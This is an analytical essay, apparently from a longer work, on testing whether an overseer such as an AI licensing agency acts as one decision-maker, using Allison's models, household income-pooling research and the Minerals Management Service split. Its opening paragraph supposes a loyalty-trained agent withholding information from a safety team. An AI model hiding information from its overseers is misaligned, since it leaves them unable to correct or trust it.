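Throughout PrincipalBench, the agent knows whose side it should be on. If a couple owned the car, and one of them would accept $12,000 while the other insisted on $14,000, being loyal would not settle which minimum the agent should defend. Training for loyalty could even make divided principals harder to serve. An agent that is briefed by the product team and has learned to distrust everyone else might withhold information from the safety team as firmly as it would from a used-car buyer.

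## Testing whether an overseer acts as one

Outsiders usually see an overseer's decisions but not the discussions behind them. An agency might refuse a licence because it has one settled policy or because its safety unit has just outmanoeuvred its growth unit, and the two cases call for different predictions about what the agency will do next. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about how to tell such cases apart in governments, and economists who study families have developed a sharper test.

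### Allison's three models of government

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison gave three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Each addressed why the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba, why the United States responded with a naval quarantine, and why the Soviet Union then withdrew the missiles.

Model I, the rational actor model, treats a government as one person who compares the options and picks the one that best serves their goals. On this account, the Soviet Union mainly wanted to improve its position in the nuclear balance. Model II, the organisational process model, treats government actions as the output of routines. The Soviets built the missile sites in their usual pattern, perhaps only out of routine. In Model III, the governmental politics model, officials with different aims bargain, and the result may be something none of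 them intended.

The three explanations are hard to tell apart because they can all fit the same event. If the licensing agency takes nine months to approve a model, it may value caution, its standard review may take that long, or its two units may have spent most of that time bargaining.

### Bendor and Hammond's critique

Bendor and Hammond (1992) argued in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that the unitary model never had a fair test, although many readers had concluded from Allison's book that such models explain governments badly. Allison mostly explained each action by a single goal, but a rational actor can have several goals and trade them off. He also ignored uncertainty and left out how the other side might respond. Two rational governments can end up with a result that both dislike, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a bad outcome is not evidence that a government was divided.

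Their most serious complaint is that Allison did not properly derive the predictions of Models II and III. One of his propositions is that an ad hoc group around the president, not a formal body, will make the central decisions in a nuclear crisis. The idea that officials bargain doesn't imply this, so we would learn little about whether they bargain by confirming it. Another proposition is that officials' views depend on the office they hold. The US defence secretary took a fairly dovish position early in the crisis, while many of his uniformed subordinates were hawkish. But Model III also includes personality, past commitments and personal debts, so it could accommodate a dovish or a hawkish secretary equally well.

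Model II's main prediction, that simple rules produce simple behaviour, is logically wrong. In Bendor and Hammond's example, a rule sets the next period's value at 3.7 × x × (1 − x), where x is the current value. Starting from 0.40, it produces 0.89, 0.37, 0.86, 0.44 and 0.91. If these were an agency's approval rates in successive years, an observer might well suspect a power struggle, even though a single fixed rule produced them.

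Heated arguments also do not show that officials want different things. Bendor and Hammond point out that Kennedy's advisers may have shared a goal and disagreed about how to reach it. They read Allison's own evidence as showing that the quarantine was the option Kennedy and his closest associates favoured, not a compromise he had to accept.

A more general defence of the unitary model is that it was never meant as a description. Scholars of international relations use it mainly so that they can concentrate on how states deal with one another. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory may have unrealistic assumptions as long as its predictions are accurate. On this view, proof that an agency's units are in conflict would not refute the model unless its predictions also failed.

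That defence works only if the model makes predictions that could fail. Calling a government a unitary rational actor implies that its preferences are consistent but, as Bendor and Hammond note, does not show which policy to expect. A modeller who can choose the government's goals after seeing what it did can explain almost anything. The model therefore needs a prediction that holds whatever the goals are.

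### Who receives the money in a family

Household economics has a test for whether a couple acts as a single decision-maker. If it does, with one utility function and one budget, its spending depends on its total income and not on which partner receives it, which economists call income pooling. A pound paid to the wife should then have the same effect on every kind of purchase as a pound paid to the husband, whatever the couple likes to buy.

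Earnings are a poor test of this because whatever makes one partner earn more may also affect what the couple buys. A change in government payments is a better test. Until 1977, British parents received support for their children largely through a tax allowance, which typically raised the father's take-home pay. By 1979, the government had phased it out and replaced it with a cash benefit paid directly to the mother. Fisher (2015), in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*, puts the amount transferred between parents at about 6% of an average household's spending.

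In 1997, Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales used a national survey of family spending to study the change. They found that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing. In later work that Fisher summarises, Jennifer Ward-Batts estimated that spending on women's clothing rose by about 22% and spending on men's fell by 43%. Families also spent more of their income on toys and pocket money and less on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff.

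These studies use clothing because it is easy to tell whose it is. Economists call such goods assignable. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) still uses men's and women's clothing to estimate how couples divide their resources.

*Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Hotchkiss, 2005) casts doubt on this result. It found the same shift towards women's clothing among couples without children, whom the reform did not affect. Fashion, prices or women's growing employment might therefore explain some or all of the shift. Hotchkiss could not rule out either bargaining or pooling. Other research on the reform has found no such shift among childless couples, so the disagreement depends partly on how researchers analyse the survey. The reform also turned a tax allowance into a visible cash payment, and families may treat the two differently whoever receives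 them.

Fisher repeated the test on a 2003 reform that moved a large part of British tax credits from fathers' pay packets to the main carer, usually the mother. He studied 3,757 couples, comparing those in which the man's pay was in the lowest quarter with those in which it was in the middle half. The clothing result did not recur, since neither the estimated 14.5% rise in spending on women's clothes nor the 4.7% rise for men's was distinguishable from zero. But poorer families cut their gambling by about 34% relative to the others and spent more on toys and home improvements.

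The estimate for home improvements may be unreliable. Fisher reports a rise of 108.6%, but his formula and coefficient of 2.473 imply a rise of about 1,086%. Spending started at only £1.31 a week, so a few expensive kitchens could change the estimate substantially.

He suggests that couples had stopped arguing about clothes, which had become much cheaper and which families increasingly bought with the groceries. If so, a test that looked only at clothing would have wrongly concluded that couples now acted as one. Searching through many kinds of spending risks wrongly concluding that they did not, because some kinds will change by chance. Fisher partly addresses this by explaining in advance why several of them should rise or fall.

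### One weight or no agreement at all

A failed pooling test shows that a couple does not maximise one fixed utility function, but it does not show what the couple does instead. *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) tests whether couples bargain efficiently, meaning they reach Pareto-optimal outcomes. Such a couple maximises a weighted sum of two utilities, but the weights may depend on prices and on who earns what.

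Their test starts from a fact about individuals. Imagine that the price of wine rises by £1 and that a shopper receives just enough money to be no worse off. The effect on her bus travel must equal the effect that a £1 rise in bus fares, with the same kind of compensation, would have on her purchases of wine. This property is called Slutsky symmetry. In a couple, a price change can also alter the partners' relative influence, which breaks the symmetry. It can do so only in a restricted way, because every price works through the same number, the weight w on one partner's utility. The effect of price j on purchases of good i is

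S_ij = M_ij + a_i × b_j

Here M is symmetric, a_i is the effect of the weight on purchases of good i, and b_j is the effect of price j on the weight.

Browning and Chiappori applied this to surveys of household spending in Canada. The data contradicted symmetry for couples but not for single people, which suggests that the method does not reject every household. The data also contradicted income pooling for couples. They were consistent with the weaker conditions for an efficient couple, but this does not prove that couples are efficient, because conditions that allow more behaviour are harder to contradict.

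The same reasoning gives a test for an agency. Suppose that moving a little money to the safety unit adds 4 days to the average test and 10 inspections a year, while moving a few staff adds 6 days and 15 inspections. The ratio of added days to added inspections is the same for both transfers, as it should be if the units bargain efficiently and each transfer only changes the weight between them. If the staff had instead added 6 days and 2 inspections, a change in that weight alone could not explain both results.

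### Moving powers between an overseer's units

The household test can be applied to oversight as a reallocation test. Someone outside the agency moves budget, staff or veto power from one unit to another, while total resources and the legal mandate stay unchanged. If the agency acts as a unitary overseer, its decisions should not change as a result.

Of the three kinds of transfer, moving a veto gives the clearest test. It adds nothing to what the agency can do, and if every unit wanted the same decisions, it would not matter which unit held the veto. Moving money also works well if the agency can spend it on anything, because a single overseer would spend the total as before. But if the legislature requires the safety unit to spend its new money on inspections, even a unitary agency may inspect more. Staff are harder still to redeploy, since a specialist in trade policy cannot test a model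 for dangerous behaviour.

A coalition can also pass the test. In the earlier licensing example, the agency chose a restricted release whenever the safety unit's weight was between about 0.44 and 0.67. A transfer that raised the weight from 0.50 to 0.60 would change the balance of power without changing any of these decisions. Decisions that vary by degree, such as the length of a test or the size of a fine, show small shifts that would not change a choice among three options.

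Even units whose members do not cooperate can pass the test. *Distributional effects household models separate spheres and income pooling* analyses couples in which each partner decides separately how much to contribute to shared goods. When both contribute to the same good, moving a little income from one partner to the other does not change what the couple consumes, so they appear to pool their income.

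Suppose the safety and growth units each divide a budget between their own projects and a shared testing laboratory, and each wants to maximise its own project spending multiplied by the laboratory's total funding. A unit that contributes at all will then do so until its own project spending equals the laboratory's total funding.

| Safety unit's budget | Growth unit's budget | Laboratory | Safety unit's projects | Growth unit's projects |
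|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

As the safety unit's budget rises from 6 to 8, it contributes more to the laboratory and the growth unit contributes less by the same amount, so the laboratory's total funding stays the same. The units are free-riding, since both would score 18 instead of 16 if the laboratory received 6 and each unit spent 3 on its own projects. But an observer who saw no change in the total might conclude that the agency acted as one. Only a transfer large enough to stop one unit contributing would show that the units act separately, so finding no effect from a smaller transfer is weak evidence that the agency acts as one.

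### Changing the order or the office

A second test varies the order in which the overseer compares options. A unitary overseer that chooses between two release plans and then compares the winner with a third should end up with the same plan whichever pair came first. If the overseer is a group in which majorities prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, the final plan will depend on the order. Bendor and Hammond describe research showing that an organisation's structure can affect choices much as a legislature's agenda does, because it determines who compares which options.

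They illustrate the influence of structure with the political scientist Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 US defence budget. One proposal would have replaced the separate army, navy and air force with commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. The dispute between the air force and navy over whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea would have moved inside the all-out war command. The air force's internal dispute over tactical and strategic aircraft would have become one between two commands. Schilling thought the conflicts would survive, but that different people would settle them under different political conditions.

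An overseer that acts as one can also show order effects. It may learn something from comparing the first two plans and use it to judge the third. A single tired official may also favour whichever plan she saw last. Bendor and Hammond criticise Allison for going straight from a perfectly rational individual to an organisation of fallible people, which makes the organisation look responsible for faults that any individual might have. An agency should therefore be compared with one fallible official who receives the same files in the same two orders.

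The third test is to ask different offices the same question. A developer might ask both units of the licensing agency whether retraining an approved model requires a new licence. Their answers may differ even if the agency has a single policy. If each official independently misreads the rule 10% of the time, two officials will give different answers 18% of the time. Asking two officials in the same office shows how much disagreement comes from ordinary error, and only disagreement beyond that level suggests that the offices differ. The test works best with made-up cases, because real applicants may choose the office they expect to agree with them. An office that knows about the test may also consult the other before it answers.

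### When one overseer looks like several

All these tests can give false alarms. Suppose an observer thinks an agency is equally likely to be a coalition or a single actor. Suppose also that a coalition's decisions would change after a transfer of power 60% of the time, while a single actor's would change 20% of the time for unrelated reasons. Seeing a change should raise the observer's confidence that the agency is a coalition from 50% to 75%. If a good comparison group cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 5%, the same change would raise it to 92%.

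Secrecy can cause false alarms. An agency may have intelligence it cannot publish that leads it to refuse one developer and approve another that looks identical. A court or auditor with access to the files could check this. An observer without access can still check whether the unexplained differences depend on which office handled the case. If secret facts explain the differences, they should not depend on the office, unless the agency sends sensitive cases to a particular one.

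New information is harder to separate from a transfer of power, because the two often come together. A legislature is most likely to give a safety unit more staff just after a serious incident, when a single overseer would become stricter anyway. A change of leader can also make a unitary agency look inconsistent. If the head settles every dispute, the agency can be unitary both before and after she leaves, even though her successor's different goals lead to different decisions. It may help to look at which decisions changed and when, since a new leader should affect all of them from the day she takes over, while a new veto should affect only those it covers.

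A single overseer may also send mixed signals on purpose, as the US Defense Department perhaps did in 2026 when it threatened Anthropic while negotiating with it. Bendor and Hammond show that unpredictability can be the best policy for a single rational actor. In their example, the United States decides how closely to inspect Cuba while the Soviet Union decides whether to install missiles there, and each does best by acting unpredictably.

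Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gains 2 by skipping a safety test if the agency inspects lightly and loses 6 if it inspects thoroughly. If the agency inspects thoroughly at random a quarter of the time, the developer expects 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0 from skipping the test. Slightly more frequent thorough inspections would deter the developer, and the agency would save nearly three quarters of the cost of inspecting everyone thoroughly. To outsiders, though, the agency would seem strict with one developer and careless with the next. If the choice is random, it should be unrelated to the office, the official or the applicant, which an observer can check with enough cases.

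### The break-up of the Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service had duties that could conflict. It leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds, and enforced safety rules on the same companies. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into three.

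| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2010 | The rig explodes |
| May 2010 | Salazar orders the division and suspends deepwater drilling, and the agency's director leaves |
| June 2010 | Michael Bromwich takes over the agency, which gets a new name |
| October 2010 | Revenue collection moves to a separate office, new drilling safety rules take effect, and the suspension ends |
| October 2011 | Leasing and safety enforcement become separate bureaus |
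| December 2011 | A new director takes over the safety bureau from Bromwich |

Comparing decisions from before April 2010 with those from 2012 would be a poor reallocation test. By 2012, the accident had shown everyone that deepwater wells were more dangerous than assumed, and the government had changed the rules and the leadership. A regulator with no internal divisions would probably have become stricter too.

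A better comparison is October 2011, when safety was separated from leasing. By then the accident was a year and a half old and the new rules had been in force for a year. Bromwich, who had run the combined agency, led the new safety bureau for its first two months. If decisions on similar drilling permits changed abruptly that month, the separation would be a plausible cause.

Even so, two months would provide few comparable permits. Officials had also known since May 2010 that the division was coming, so they may have started to act separately long before it took effect. Both bureaus still answered to the interior secretary, who could have imposed one policy on them before and after. Salazar also chose the reorganisation himself, unlike the British couples, who did not choose to have child benefit paid to a different spouse. If he wanted tougher enforcement, that could explain both the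 new structure and any tougher decisions.

The Bureau of Land Management could serve as a comparison group because it is in the same department and does both jobs, leasing federal land for drilling and inspecting the wells. If the bureau became equally strict at the same time, the offshore split probably did not cause the change, just as the clothing purchases of childless couples cast doubt on the effect of child benefit. If the bureau did not, the accident could still explain the change offshore, since it happened there.

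The other two tests fit the case only loosely. Companies still needed a lease, then an approved exploration plan, then a drilling permit, so the order of decisions hardly changed. After October 2011, one bureau approved the plan and the other approved the permit, so a disagreement that had once stayed inside the agency could now appear as two public decisions. But the bureaus were answering different legal questions about the same well, so different answers would not necessarily mean they had different aims.

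In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the safety bureau had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement, and still used policies from before the accident. Either a unitary model or Allison's Model II, in which officials keep their old routines after a reorganisation, could explain why the reorganisation had changed so little.
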